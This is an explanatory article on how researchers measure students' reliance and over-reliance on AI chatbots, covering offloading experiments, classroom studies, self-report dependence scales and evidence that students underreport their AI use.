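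All of these scores treat the final answer as the goal. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier hotel-review experiment and found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from the participants' opinions. With an AI like that, accepting nearly all of its advice gets the best score, so the scores would not help a teacher identify over-reliance in a student who copied a correct proof.

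### Choosing between memory and a reminder

Offloading experiments can detect excessive use of a tool even when the tool makes no mistakes. In a series of experiments by Sam Gilbert and colleagues at University College London, the tool is a simple reminder. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) uses the latest version of the task. Participants drag numbered circles in order to the bottom of a box on a screen. Some circles are blue, orange or pink for two seconds, then turn yellow. When participants reach one of these circles in the sequence, they must drag it to the edge of the box that matches its original colour. They can either remember the colour or set a reminder by moving the circle next to the correct edge as soon as it appears.

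Each of these special circles earns 10 points if she relies on memory. With reminders it earns between 2 and 9 points, and the offer changes from one trial to the next. On some trials the computer imposes a method, which gives the researchers her accuracy with each. They can then calculate the offer at which both methods would earn her the same:

break-even offer = 10 × accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders

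If a participant gets 60% right from memory and 100% with reminders, her break-even offer is 6 points. She should rely on memory when the offer is lower and use reminders when it is higher. The researchers also estimate the offer at which she actually starts choosing reminders. If that is 4 points, she has a bias of 2 points towards reminders.

In Ngai and Gilbert's first experiment, with 164 people, the group without training had an average break-even offer of 6.66 points but switched to reminders at 5.06 on average, a bias of 1.60. An average member would therefore tend to accept an offer of 6 points. After allowing for mistakes, she would earn about 5.8 points per circle with reminders, when she could have earned 6.5 from memory.

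A second group predicted their scores on five practice trials and then learned how well they had done. Their bias was about half as large, at 0.81 points. In another experiment, with 416 people, making predictions without feedback did not reduce the bias. People apparently set too many reminders partly because they underestimate their memories.

*Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reports that the bias is consistent across studies and that differences between people are stable over time, so the score may reflect a lasting tendency. Paying people for performance reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The paper argues that people also set reminders to avoid mental effort.

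If so, some of the "bias" may be a reasonable choice. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* defines optimal offloading as the best balance of costs and benefits, and counts reduced mental demand among the benefits. But the break-even formula includes only accuracy and points. Someone who gives up 0.7 points per circle to reduce mental effort has made a mistake only if she would rather have had the points.

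The formula also leaves out the value of learning. A circle's colour doesn't matter after the trial ends, but practice at solving equations is supposed to help students later. A teacher could copy the design by offering 10 points for each equation solved alone and 6 for each one solved with a chatbot. She could then tell whether her students maximised their points that day. To judge whether they used the chatbot too much for their own good, she would also have to value what they could later do without it.

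Reminder experiments provide little evidence about that later harm. Gilbert and colleagues describe an experiment in which using reminders had no effect on unaided memory shortly afterwards, and they warn against inferring long-term harm from short-term evidence. Short-term evidence is also a weak basis for ruling it out. Gilbert and colleagues also stress the disadvantage of refusing a useful tool. In one study, participants forgot roughly 45% of items when relying on memory and roughly 5% with reminders.

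### Students and chatbots

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studied advice-taking in real classes at Johns Hopkins University. In autumn 2023, students in study sessions for science, mathematics, economics and public health courses worked on quiz questions for 30 minutes with GPT-4 instead of human peers. Of the 216 students assigned to the AI, 182 used it at least once, producing 315 conversations.

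Zheng and colleagues didn't collect first answers, because a student who is still learning may not have one. For each conversation, they recorded whether the AI was correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed its advice and whether her final answer was right. Another model, GPT-4o, made the first three judgements. It agreed with human coders more than 85% of the time, but the researchers checked this on fewer than 30 conversations.

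| AI's response | Conversations | Student followed it | Followed it and ended wrong | Ignored it and ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 66 | 46 |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 13 | 17 |

The remaining 47 responses were correct but irrelevant. Zheng and colleagues concluded that students did not uniformly over-rely on the AI, partly because more students failed after ignoring good advice (46) than after following bad advice (13). However, students received good advice nearly four times as often as bad advice. The two problems were about equally common relative to how often students received each kind of advice, since students ignored good advice and failed in 22% of cases and followed bad advice and failed in 23%. Students also followed correct advice 62% of the time and wrong advice 54% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

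Half the students who followed correct advice still got the question wrong. In one example, a student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy, received the right one and then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently because she hadn't converted the temperature from Celsius to kelvin. Zheng and colleagues classified this as following correct advice, yet when explaining the example, they wrote that she had not followed it. Whether a student followed advice is hard to code when the AI supplies one step and the student does the rest.

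Shodunke and Olayemi (2026), in *Trust and Cognitive Shifts*, also collected a first answer but used open-ended questions, such as whether a statement can be true if nobody can prove it. The 21 engineering undergraduates then saw a response from the AI tool they trusted most and could revise their own. They did so in only two of 45 opportunities.

Shodunke and Olayemi scored the revisions by comparing the words in each student's first answer, final answer and AI response, with similarity measured from 0 to 1. They divided how much closer the answer moved to the AI's text by how much it changed overall. The result is roughly equivalent to weight of advice, but for prose. For example, if the first and final answers have a similarity of 0.6, the total change is 0.4. If similarity to the AI's text rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the answer has moved 0.3 closer to that text, which is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75%,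 of the total change.

One of the two revisions became much closer to the AI's text, and the other changed a great deal but came no closer to it. The method doesn't measure whether either answer improved. It also depends on shared vocabulary, so a student who took the AI's idea and put it in her own words could score close to zero.

Two revisions in 45 is weak evidence that students think independently of AI, because they had already written their answers and revising meant extra work on an online survey. In ordinary coursework, many would have opened the chatbot before writing an answer.

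### Essays and open problems

An essay rarely involves a single recommendation to accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot can influence someone over many turns and that a reply can be partly right. They ask how to score a user who is persuaded by the chatbot's argument for one option but chooses the other. Neither the switch fraction nor Schemmer and colleagues' ratios provide a way to score such a user.

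The ratios can still be useful for the factual claims in an essay. A teacher could give Ana and Ben a draft about the First World War with ten checkable claims, two of them false, and count how many false claims each student removes and how many true ones each keeps. A short quiz beforehand would show which facts they already knew. The teacher needs both counts because a student who deletes half the draft at random can also remove errors. The result would apply only to checking facts, since Ben could correct both false claims and still submit an argument he had no part in making.

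Guo and colleagues' distinction also applies here, but only as a question to ask about a student's work. Ana may use a lot of the AI's text and choose it well, while a classmate uses a little and picks the worst parts. To measure those two losses, someone would have to say which combination of Ana's ideas and the AI's would have made the best essay, and experienced markers could reasonably disagree.

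Researchers could adapt reminder experiments to study when students choose to hand over work on an open-ended task, such as an essay, by offering different rewards for drafting alone and drafting with AI. But calculating the break-even point requires an accuracy for each method. Essay marks could stand in for accuracy, although a polished AI draft would earn good marks whether or not the student understood it.

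A chatbot's influence may be hardest to measure when it comes before the student has made any decision. If the chatbot's first reply attributes the war to railway timetables, Ana could rewrite every sentence and still be defending the chatbot's thesis. Asking her to write down a thesis before she opens the chatbot would provide a first answer to compare with the finished essay. It would also make her do some of the thinking she might otherwise have left to the AI.

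## Questionnaires on reliance and dependence

A questionnaire can cover a whole term of essays in ten minutes, whereas an advice-taking task covers a few dozen decisions in one sitting, and most of its scores need questions with right answers. But a questionnaire records only the student's own account of what she does. Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) chose this method in *Measuring undergraduate students' reliance on generative AI during problem-solving* because the outcome of a complex problem is often not clearly right or wrong and not known immediately. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of unhealthy AI use and found that almost all relied on surveys.

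### How researchers build a scale

A self-report scale combines a student's ratings of several statements, called items, into a score. Researchers usually write more items than they need. In *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) wrote 26 items for a scale they named AIDep-22. They adapted items about anxiety and failed attempts to cut down from scales of phone addiction, and items about usefulness from questionnaires on why people adopt new technology. The finished scale can measure only what these initial items cover, because the statistical tests used to find bad items can't supply missing ones.

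Five specialists then rated every item for clarity, relevance and necessity. Wu and colleagues removed four items and reworded five. One deleted item was about feeling "unsettled" without AI, which another item on feeling uneasy already covered. Experts can judge whether the items match the definition but may misjudge how students will read them, so 30 undergraduates tried the draft and explained what they thought each item meant.

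Researchers then use factor analysis to find groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. They treat each group as the product of a hidden common source, called a factor. An item's loading shows how closely its answers follow the factor. Squaring the loading gives the share of variation in the item's answers that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.8 means 64% and 0.25 means about 6%.

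Exploratory factor analysis finds groups of related items, called factors, without the researcher specifying them in advance. Wu and colleagues gave their 22 remaining items to 400 students and found four factors, which together accounted for 63% of the variation. A single factor accounted for only about 27%. Researchers choose the names of the factors, so a group of items about asking AI for quick answers could be called "cognitive dependence" or "saving time" with the same statistical results.

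In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies the groups of items in advance and checks how well they reproduce the correlations in the data, preferably data from new people. Two common measures of fit are the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect match and conventionally acceptable at 0.90 or above, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which is 0 for a perfect match and conventionally acceptable at 0.08 or below. In a second sample of 400 students, AIDep-22 fit extremely closely, with a CFI of 0.994 and an RMSEA of 0.018.

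Good fit to a factor model shows that the items correlate in the way the researcher proposed, but it doesn't show that the answers match what students do. Suppose students who like to appear careful agree with four statements about checking AI output, and everyone else disagrees. The four items would correlate strongly and fit a "checking" factor well, even if no student had ever checked any output.

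Researchers usually report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. When the items have similar spreads, it depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The 22 items of AIDep-22 have an alpha of 0.87. The four items on "Dependent" reliance in the GenAI Reliance Types Scale (GenAI-RTS), Hossain and Nawmi's questionnaire on academic writing, have an alpha of 0.88. By the formula, these alphas require an average correlation between items of only about 0.23 for the 22 items, but about 0.65 for the four. Nearly equal alphas can therefore come from a long list of loosely related statements or a short list of near-repetitions. Hossain and Nawmi recognise this repetition in their own scale and suggest broadening the items.

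A researcher who wants to compare groups also has to test measurement invariance, which means that the items work alike in each group. Suppose men and women are equally uneasy about writing without AI, but women admit it more readily. Women will score higher on an item about unease, and the gap will reflect candour rather than dependence. The test has three stages:

- *Configural invariance:* the same items group together in both groups.
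- *Metric invariance:* the loadings are also equal.
- *Scalar invariance:* people at the same level of the factor also give the same average answer to each item, whichever group they belong to.

Comparing group averages requires configural, metric and scalar invariance. An item on which women are unusually candid would fail the test for scalar invariance. But if women were more candid to a similar degree on every item, researchers could not use the test to distinguish their candour from greater dependence.

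Wu and colleagues reported that men were more emotionally dependent on AI than women, with averages of 4.09 and 3.81 on a five-point scale. However, they tested only configural and metric invariance, and did so between their two samples rather than between men and women. The gap may therefore be real, or men and women may answer questions about their feelings differently.

### Hou and colleagues: reliance on one task

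Hou and colleagues gave their Reliance Behaviors Scale to first- and second-year undergraduates on a digital literacy course in Singapore, after the students had finished a group activity with AI. They wrote items for three stages of problem-solving (identifying the problem, exploring information and producing a solution) and for reliance on the AI, on oneself and on other students. An exploratory analysis of 800 responses to an activity about building a 3D maze produced four factors:

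| Factor | What students report doing |
|---|---|
| Reflective use | Revising prompts, reading replies critically, using AI to improve their own first drafts |
| Cautious use | Spotting errors, sometimes discarding what the AI produced |
| Thoughtless use | Copying the task description into the AI, pasting its output without major changes |
| Collaborative use | Discussing the AI's output with group mates and correcting it together |

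The four-factor model fitted adequately in another 730 responses to the maze activity and in 1,173 responses to a policy-drafting activity. Alpha for the whole scale was 0.84. That figure is of little use to a teacher because the total adds reflective use to thoughtless use, so only the four separate scores have a clear meaning.

Students reported more reflective, thoughtless and collaborative use in the maze activity than in the policy activity. Hou and colleagues conclude that reliance depends on the task, which is a good reason to ask about a particular task rather than about AI in general. It is odd, though, that reflective and thoughtless use rose together. Students may have used the AI more for coding, which gave them more opportunities for both. The items may also mean different things in the two activities, because pasted code that runs may need no changes, while a pasted policy probably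 needs some.

Hou and colleagues checked the answers against behaviour by comparing the responses of high-scoring groups with their chat histories. This is better evidence than most scales have, but it lacks the most important comparison, which is with low scorers. If 18 of 20 students who scored high on thoughtless use pasted the AI's answer, and so did 18 of the 20 lowest scorers, the score would not help predict who pastes. Hou and colleagues list wider validation as future work and add that the scale may not adequately capture cautious use or reliance on AI to identify a problem.

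### AIDep-22: dependence as a lasting pattern

Wu and colleagues set out to measure a persistent pattern in which a student's feelings, work, thinking and self-control come to depend on AI. Students rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages below combine both samples, a total of 800 students at one university in Southwest China.

| Dimension | Items | Sample item | Average |
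|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 5 | "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI." | 3.90 |
| Functional dependence | 6 | "I feel inadequate in my studies without the support of AI." | 4.08 |
| Cognitive dependence | 5 | "I often ask AI for answers directly without thinking for myself first." | 3.91 |
| Loss of control | 6 | "I know I shouldn't rely too much on AI, but I can't control myself." | 3.87 |

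These averages are surprisingly high. Wu and colleagues classify an average of 3.50 or more as high dependence, and the overall average was 3.94 (SD = 0.39). If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, nearly nine in ten students would be classified as highly dependent. Yet 74% of the students used AI only one to four times a week, and 11% used it rarely or never. A typical student is unlikely to have lost control of something she did only a few times a week.

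One possible reason is that agreeing with any of the 22 items raises the score. Wu and colleagues mixed pleasant statements with unpleasant ones to discourage automatic agreement, but feeling "supported" by AI and feeling anxious without it both count towards dependence. Students who tend to agree with whatever they read will therefore look dependent. Wu and colleagues also set the cut-offs by dividing up the rating scale, without comparing scores with those of students who had sought help or failed to work without AI.

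The correlations with other variables are more encouraging, although all of them rely on students' own reports. Students who scored higher had less confidence in their academic ability (a correlation of −0.46). Some of that correlation may come from overlapping questions, since feeling inadequate without AI is close to low confidence. Dependence was correlated with the variety of uses (0.48) and the frequency of use (0.37), but only weakly with time spent (0.12), which fits the view that dependence is more than heavy use.

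It is less clear whether the four dimensions belong in one total. They correlated at only 0.21 to 0.26, so a student's emotional dependence only weakly predicts whether she hands over her thinking. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, a later study with the same 22 items, again found an acceptable fit for four factors, with a CFI of 0.955. But its overall alpha was 0.93, which by the formula above implies an average correlation between items of about 0.38 instead of 0.23. Each dimension was about as consistent as before, so most of the extra correlation must be between items from different dimensions. The same total may therefore measure one broad tendency in one group of students and four loosely related habits in another.

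Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single university, relied on self-report and cannot establish causation. They recommend comparing the scores with logs from AI platforms.

### GenAI-RTS: types of reliance in writing

Hossain and Nawmi worked in the opposite order from Hou and colleagues, first defining four types of reliance from theory and then writing items for each. The types differ in how much control the writer keeps over the thinking and how much of the writing she hands over to AI. After three faculty experts reviewed 25 items, the researchers kept 20, which 382 undergraduates at a US university rated from 1 to 7.

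| Type | Sample item | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic: Deliberate Use | "I set clear objectives for using generative AI tools before each writing session." | 3.54 |
| Strategic: Critical Evaluation | "I verify facts in text produced by generative AI tools against authoritative sources." | 5.11 |
| Instrumental | "I use generative AI tools to rephrase or clarify complex sentences in my drafts." | 3.92 |
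| Dialogic | "I pose follow-up questions to generative AI tools" to get fuller or subtler answers | 4.29 |
| Dependent | "I incorporate suggestions from generative AI tools into my drafts with minimal revision." | 2.64 |

Hossain and Nawmi compared six ways of grouping the items. A model with four factors, one for each type, fitted badly (CFI 0.80, RMSEA 0.12). Splitting Strategic reliance into planning and checking raised the CFI to 0.92 and lowered the RMSEA to 0.08, close to the conventional limits. Students apparently check AI output without planning their use of it, or at least report doing so. Hossain and Nawmi tested all six groupings on the same students and say the five-factor structure needs testing on a new sample.

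The scale also passed all three stages of invariance testing between women and men, first-generation students and others, and science and technology majors and others. The CFI fell by no more than 0.002 at any stage, well within the usual limit of 0.01. Score differences between these groups are therefore less likely to come from one group reading particular items differently. The sample was too small to test invariance across racial groups, or for the 25 students who were non-binary, genderqueer or transgender.

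Good fit doesn't remove a problem with the Deliberate Use items. Three of the four describe planned use of AI, such as setting aside blocks of time for it. The fourth, about avoiding AI unless it serves a planned objective, had a loading of only 0.25. Hossain and Nawmi propose replacing it or rewording it to match the other three. That would make the items more consistent, but it would also remove the only one about holding back, which they took as evidence of Deliberate Use in the interviews. A student they call Tyler said he used AI only "as a last resort". He could reasonably disagree with all three planned-use items and score low on the type he was supposed to illustrate.

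The classification of the outline item is also doubtful. Asking AI for an outline before drafting counts as Instrumental reliance, which is supposed to leave the substantive thinking to the writer. But an outline can contain most of an argument, and Hossain and Nawmi place building an argument under Dependent reliance.

#### Only 17 students

Hossain and Nawmi classified each student by the type of reliance on which she averaged highest. Strategic came first for 131 students, Instrumental for 118, Dialogic for 116 and Dependent for 17 (4.5%). The classification depends only on how a student's averages rank, so the 4.5% doesn't measure how many students over-relied on AI. A student who averages 5.5 on Dependent and 5.75 on Dialogic counts as Dialogic, even though she agrees that she accepts AI output by default. A student who disagrees with nearly every item can still count as Dependent if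 she averages 2.5 on Dependent and 2 on everything else. Hossain and Nawmi set no minimum score, propose no cut-offs and say that the classification is only for describing the sample.

The small group also limits conclusions about heavy reliance, because any comparison between Dependent students and the rest depends on 17 people, and a few unusual answers could change it.

The 14 interviews suggest another reason for the low number. Seven students described handing over whole assignments to AI, but only in the past. One said, "I wasn't learning anything, so I stopped". Hossain and Nawmi suggest that students may have changed their behaviour, or may not want to admit what they do now, in which case the scale underestimates current reliance.

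All 14 interviewees combined several types, depending on the task, so Hossain and Nawmi recommend reading the scores as a profile. One student had cut back on AI out of fear after a disputed accusation of cheating, and the scale cannot distinguish that fear from a deliberate strategy. They conclude that nobody should use the scale to screen for misconduct. They haven't tested whether scores are stable over time. They recommend five answer options instead of seven because students made little distinction between "slightly disagree" and the options next to it.

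#### Outcomes that measure AI use

The four groups of students differed on all ten of the study's measures of writing process and outcomes. These differences are not clear evidence that the type of reliance affects writing, because the outcome items were statements beginning "I use generative AI tools to", followed by a benefit such as clarity, originality or critical thinking. A student who works out her own argument would truthfully disagree that she uses AI for critical thinking, and so get a low critical-thinking score.

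*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026), a companion paper on the same 382 students, reports that Strategic users scored lowest on every outcome. Hossain argues that items like these, as worded, reward dependence and make restraint look like inability, and that researchers elsewhere make the same mistake. He is right about the wording, but his description of Strategic users as the more sophisticated thinkers goes beyond the evidence. Neither paper includes an independent grade of anyone's writing, so the low scores don't show whether Strategic users write well or badly.

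Hossain and Nawmi used outcome items that measure reported AI use and perceived benefit, and they call for studies that compare the scale with writing quality, course performance and transfer. The correlation of 0.61 between Strategic reliance and AI literacy also needs caution, because students rated their own literacy in the same survey. They did so partly on how well they evaluate AI output, which the Critical Evaluation items also cover.

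### Similar names, different constructs

The three scales differ in what they measure as well as in the evidence behind them.

| | Reliance Behaviors Scale | AIDep-22 | GenAI-RTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Behaviour during one problem-solving task | Dependence as a lasting pattern | Types of reliance in academic writing |
| Setting | One university in Singapore | One university in China | One university in the US |
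| Responses | 800 exploratory; 730 and 1,173 confirmatory | 400 exploratory; 400 confirmatory | 382, confirmatory only |
| Fit | Adequate on both tasks | CFI 0.994, RMSEA 0.018 | CFI 0.92, RMSEA 0.08 |
| Alpha | 0.84 overall; at least 0.65 for each factor | 0.87 overall; 0.85 to 0.89 for each dimension | 0.74 to 0.88 for each factor |
| Invariance across groups of students | Not tested | Not tested | Gender, first-generation status, major |
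| Evidence beyond ratings | Chat histories of high scorers | Interviews on item wording only | Interviews with 14 students across the range of scores |

Of these questionnaires, AIDep-22 has the best model fit but the least evidence about what students do. Model fit measures how well the proposed factors account for respondents' answers, so it is no reason to prefer AIDep-22 for measuring how students handle an essay.

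The same behaviour can have different labels. Hou and colleagues treat revising prompts as part of reflective use, which they consider desirable. In GenAI-RTS, refining prompts counts as Instrumental reliance, alongside condensing sources and rephrasing sentences.

The confusion is greater among scales of "dependence". *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures, describes a Generative AI Dependency Scale that covers preoccupation with AI, negative consequences and withdrawal. *Effect of GenAI Dependency on University Students' Academic Achievement* uses a scale with nearly the same name, but its 12 items cover feelings (including trust and satisfaction), behaviour and thinking. A student who is simply pleased with ChatGPT could therefore score higher on the second scale without showing any preoccupation or withdrawal.

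Some questionnaires reuse items written for another technology. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* measures dependence with five items adapted from a smartphone addiction scale. Other papers define reliance and dependence in terms of each other. *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* defines dependency as a pattern of cognitive and functional reliance, while *Development and Validation of ChatGPT Reliance Scale* defines reliance as "a degree of dependence". These definitions don't distinguish a student who uses AI a lot from one who can't stop.

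Dagnino and colleagues found the same inconsistent use of terms across the 37 studies they reviewed. Some treated dependence and addiction as synonyms, others defined dependence as over-reliance, and three used "dependence" and "reliance" interchangeably without defining either. One study that claimed to measure reliance was about emotional bonding with AI. Readers who compare findings on "AI dependence" may therefore be looking at anxiety in one study and copied homework in another.

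*Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, a narrative review, warns that strong statistics for individual scales don't mean there is agreement about what the scales measure. *Beyond AI Literacy* recommends scoring reliance, trust and dependency separately. The Metacognitive Laziness Scale measures a further construct, disengaged thinking.

### One student, two verdicts

Suppose Julia, a second-year history student, uses AI for every essay. She writes her own thesis, plans which parts to discuss with the chatbot, checks its claims in the library and rewrites any of its text she keeps. But she is tense whenever it is unavailable, and has tried and failed several times to use it less. She answers both AIDep-22 and GenAI-RTS honestly.

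| Scale | Julia's averages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIDep-22 (1 to 5) | Emotional 4.60, functional 3.67, cognitive 2.00, loss of control 4.83 | 3.82 overall, "high dependence" |
| GenAI-RTS (1 to 7) | Strategic 5.75, Dialogic 5.25, Instrumental 4.75, Dependent 2.50 | Highest on Strategic |

AIDep-22 places Julia in the group that Wu and colleagues want universities to identify and support, but GenAI-RTS places her with the careful writers, and her Dependent score is below the sample's average. That score is the mean of four items. She strongly agrees that she feels uneasy starting to write without consulting AI (7 points), but strongly disagrees that she accepts its output by default, revises it little or rarely questions it (1 point each). The resulting mean of 2.5 hides her unease.

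Ben could get the reverse result. He pastes whole drafts, but he feels no anxiety about AI and has never tried to give it up. His overall score on AIDep-22 would be 2.45, which counts as low dependence, if he averaged 1.40 on emotional dependence, 3.83 on functional, 3.60 on cognitive and 1.00 on loss of control. On GenAI-RTS he would probably be one of the few students who score highest on Dependent reliance.

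Both scales could be accurate about both students. A counsellor would want to know about Julia's failed attempts to cut down, while a writing teacher would be more worried about Ben. If the university used only AIDep-22 to decide who needs help with writing, it would select Julia and overlook Ben.

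## How far students' reports match what they do

Julia and Ben knew what they had done and answered both questionnaires honestly. Real students may hide some of their AI use, forget it, read an item differently from the researcher, or fail to notice that they had stopped thinking. These problems need different remedies. Anonymity can make it easier for students to admit to pasting an essay, but it won't help them remember how many prompts they sent in October.

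### Shame and fear of punishment

*Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) examined whether social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that look good to other people or to oneself, could explain why surveys of AI use in the same setting differ by up to 40 percentage points. The researchers asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own AI use and then about their peers' use, since people may attribute to others what they won't admit about themselves. About 60% said they used AI, but they put the figure for their peers at about 90%. In a 2025 Chicago Booth Review podcast interview, *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas said that students' most common answer for themselves was zero to one day of AI use a week, while their median answer for others was four to five days.

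The researchers then asked a separate group of undergraduates to explain the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, 98 students took part. Some said that admitting to AI use meant admitting they were "lazy" or unable to do coursework on their own, and one mentioned fear of expulsion. Ling and colleagues concluded that social desirability bias was a key reason for the gap and that surveys underestimate AI use.

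Other studies also suggest that students are reluctant to talk. Delphino (2025), in *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses*, anonymously surveyed a computing class of 120 students, and more than a quarter of respondents admitted to AI plagiarism. Only one student agreed to an interview, although some of the others may have been busy. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of shame and guilt among 19 computing students, used fellow students as interviewers because the researchers expected people to be more guarded with faculty.

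*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a study of 70 undergraduates by Rismanchian and colleagues. More than half of the students who showed clear patterns of AI use denied using it. The researchers inferred AI use from students' behaviour and writing, so those counted as denying it could include honest students who were wrongly flagged.

Students seem to be more candid about using AI when they won't be penalized for it. In the introductory computing course in *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026), students could use AI for an ethics essay and disclose it without penalty. Seven percent said they hadn't used it, and markers put the share at 6–8%. The totals could match even if the markers and students disagreed about who the non-users were, but there is no sign of widespread concealment. In HEPI's UK poll, 95% of students admitted to some AI use, so shame can't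 have led many to hide it altogether. But it could have led many to hide pasting AI text into their work, which only 12% admitted to.

### What the 30-point gap can show

The students in Chicago may instead have overestimated their peers' use. They hear classmates talk about ChatGPT and see it open on laptops, so a few heavy users could make its use seem universal. The Hechinger Report compares this with research showing that students often overestimate their peers' drinking, drug use and casual sex. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and one student in their follow-up survey suggested it.

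Imas replies that the follow-up answers mostly pointed to reluctance to admit AI use. He puts the true figure close to 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on students' laptops when he teaches. But the follow-up students were speculating about other people's answers, not admitting that they had hidden their own AI use. Seeing ChatGPT on laptops could also lead students, or a professor, to overestimate AI use. Imas accepts that nobody can be sure of the figure without records from students' computers.

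The wording of the question could also produce a gap between the two percentages. The Hechinger Report says that 90% believed the *average student* used AI, and Imas describes asking about a representative friend. If exactly 60% of students used AI and everyone knew this, all 338 could correctly say that the average student used it, producing a 40-point gap without any lying or misperception. The University of Chicago Department of Computer Science argues that the two percentages should estimate the same thing because every respondent belongs to the same population as their peers, which would be right if students had estimated what percentage of their peers used AI.

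The question about days per week is less prone to this problem, because students' answers about themselves and about a typical student should centre on similar numbers. The difference Imas describes therefore suggests that students underreport their own use or overestimate other students' use, but it doesn't show which.

To find out, researchers would need usage records for the students who said they didn't use AI, about 135 of the 338:

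| Explanation | True share using AI | Users among the 135 who said no |
|---|---|---|
| Students hide their use, and 90% is right | 90% | About 101 (75%) |
| Students are honest, and 90% is too high | 60% | None |
| Each accounts for half the gap | 75% | About 51 (38%) |

Records from 40 of the 135 students, chosen at random, would be enough to separate the extreme cases, but students who are hiding their use have the most reason to refuse to share them. Potasznik and Haehn (2026), in *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning*, instead subtract students' reports of their own use from their estimates of peer use and call the difference an "underreporting index". Students who report their own use honestly but overestimate their peers' use would also score high on this index.

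### Faulty recall and different readings

Students can misremember their AI use even when they have nothing to hide. Voncken (2025), in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared 24 sets of survey answers with 24 ChatGPT histories that users had exported and donated. He designed the survey questions to match what he could count in the histories, but did not link any person's answers to their own history.

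The survey answers and logs were roughly similar for sessions per day and minutes per session, and the survey figure for weekly sessions was only about 2.5 sessions higher. But paragraph-length prompts were about 54 percentage points more common in the survey answers, and one-line prompts were about 42 points more common in the logs. The logs also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey.

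Students may remember the prompts they put effort into and forget the quick ones. That would be a serious problem for measuring over-reliance, because the forgotten prompts would tend to be one-line requests like "Answer?" rather than thoughtful questions about an argument, which may take a paragraph to write.

Comparing groups can also hide individual errors. If Ana reports five sessions too few and Ben reports five too many, their average is still correct. With only 24 answers and 24 logs, the comparison could miss large differences. The participants also included people who used ChatGPT for work. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at a US liberal arts college, has a similar limitation. The uses students reported were broadly consistent with Claude and ChatGPT logs, but those logs came from other people.

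Students who accurately remember what they did may still interpret an item differently from researchers. One statement in GenAI-RTS describes adding AI suggestions to a draft "with minimal revision". A student who spent an hour changing most of the words but kept the chatbot's argument might disagree with the statement, while a researcher interested in who did the thinking might call the same revision minimal.

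Answer options can also hide differences in how students use AI. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) acknowledges that its five-point frequency scale could not distinguish one long, sophisticated session from several brief, shallow queries.

### Reports on a single task

Reports may be more accurate when they concern a task that has just ended. In a trial by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, adults recruited online worked on fraction problems for about 15 minutes. Afterwards, 308 people who had been free to use an AI assistant said how they had used it. Of these, 61% said they had mainly got answers from it, 27% said hints or clarifications, and 37 people (12%) said they hadn't used it. According to the chat logs, 31 of those 37 (83.8%) had sent no messages.

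The participants could report accurately because they had to remember only one short session with one assistant, and the instructions had encouraged them to use it however they liked, without penalty. A student reporting on a semester has to recall dozens of sessions, perhaps with several chatbots, decide which sessions count and estimate an average. If she can't remember them all, she may answer based on her belief that she generally checks her work.

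However, students can more easily remember whether they used an AI than describe how they used it. The check on the 37 non-users doesn't show whether the other participants correctly distinguished answers from hints. Someone who typed "Answer?" and then read the solution might describe that exchange as a clarification.

A trial at Middlebury College suggests that this matters. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. The researchers provided a ChatGPT account to the group allowed to use AI, and compared what those students reported with their logs:

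| Use of AI | In the logs | In students' reports | Shortfall relative to the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 56% | 46% | 18% |
| Drafting text | 29% | 17% | 41% |
| Editing text | 23% | 14% | 39% |

Students underreported even requests for explanations, which are hardly shameful, so some of the shortfall probably comes from forgetting or from classifying requests differently. The relative shortfall was more than twice as large for drafting and editing. Shame could explain the difference, even though the students had permission to use AI, or students could believe that asking for a sample paragraph and adapting it doesn't count as drafting.

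### Noticing that one has stopped thinking

Metacognitive disengagement is especially hard to self-report, because noticing it requires the self-monitoring that may have lapsed. Suppose Kofi and Lena each use AI for ten homework problems, and a researcher asks how often they accepted an answer without thinking about it:

reported lapses = actual lapses × share noticed

Kofi has eight lapses in engagement but notices only a quarter of them, so he reports two. Lena has four, notices them all and reports four. Lena therefore scores as more disengaged on the questionnaire, although she had half as many lapses and monitored herself better. Promising anonymity wouldn't help, since Kofi is already reporting every lapse he noticed. Asking straight after the homework might not help either, because he can't recall lapses he didn't notice.

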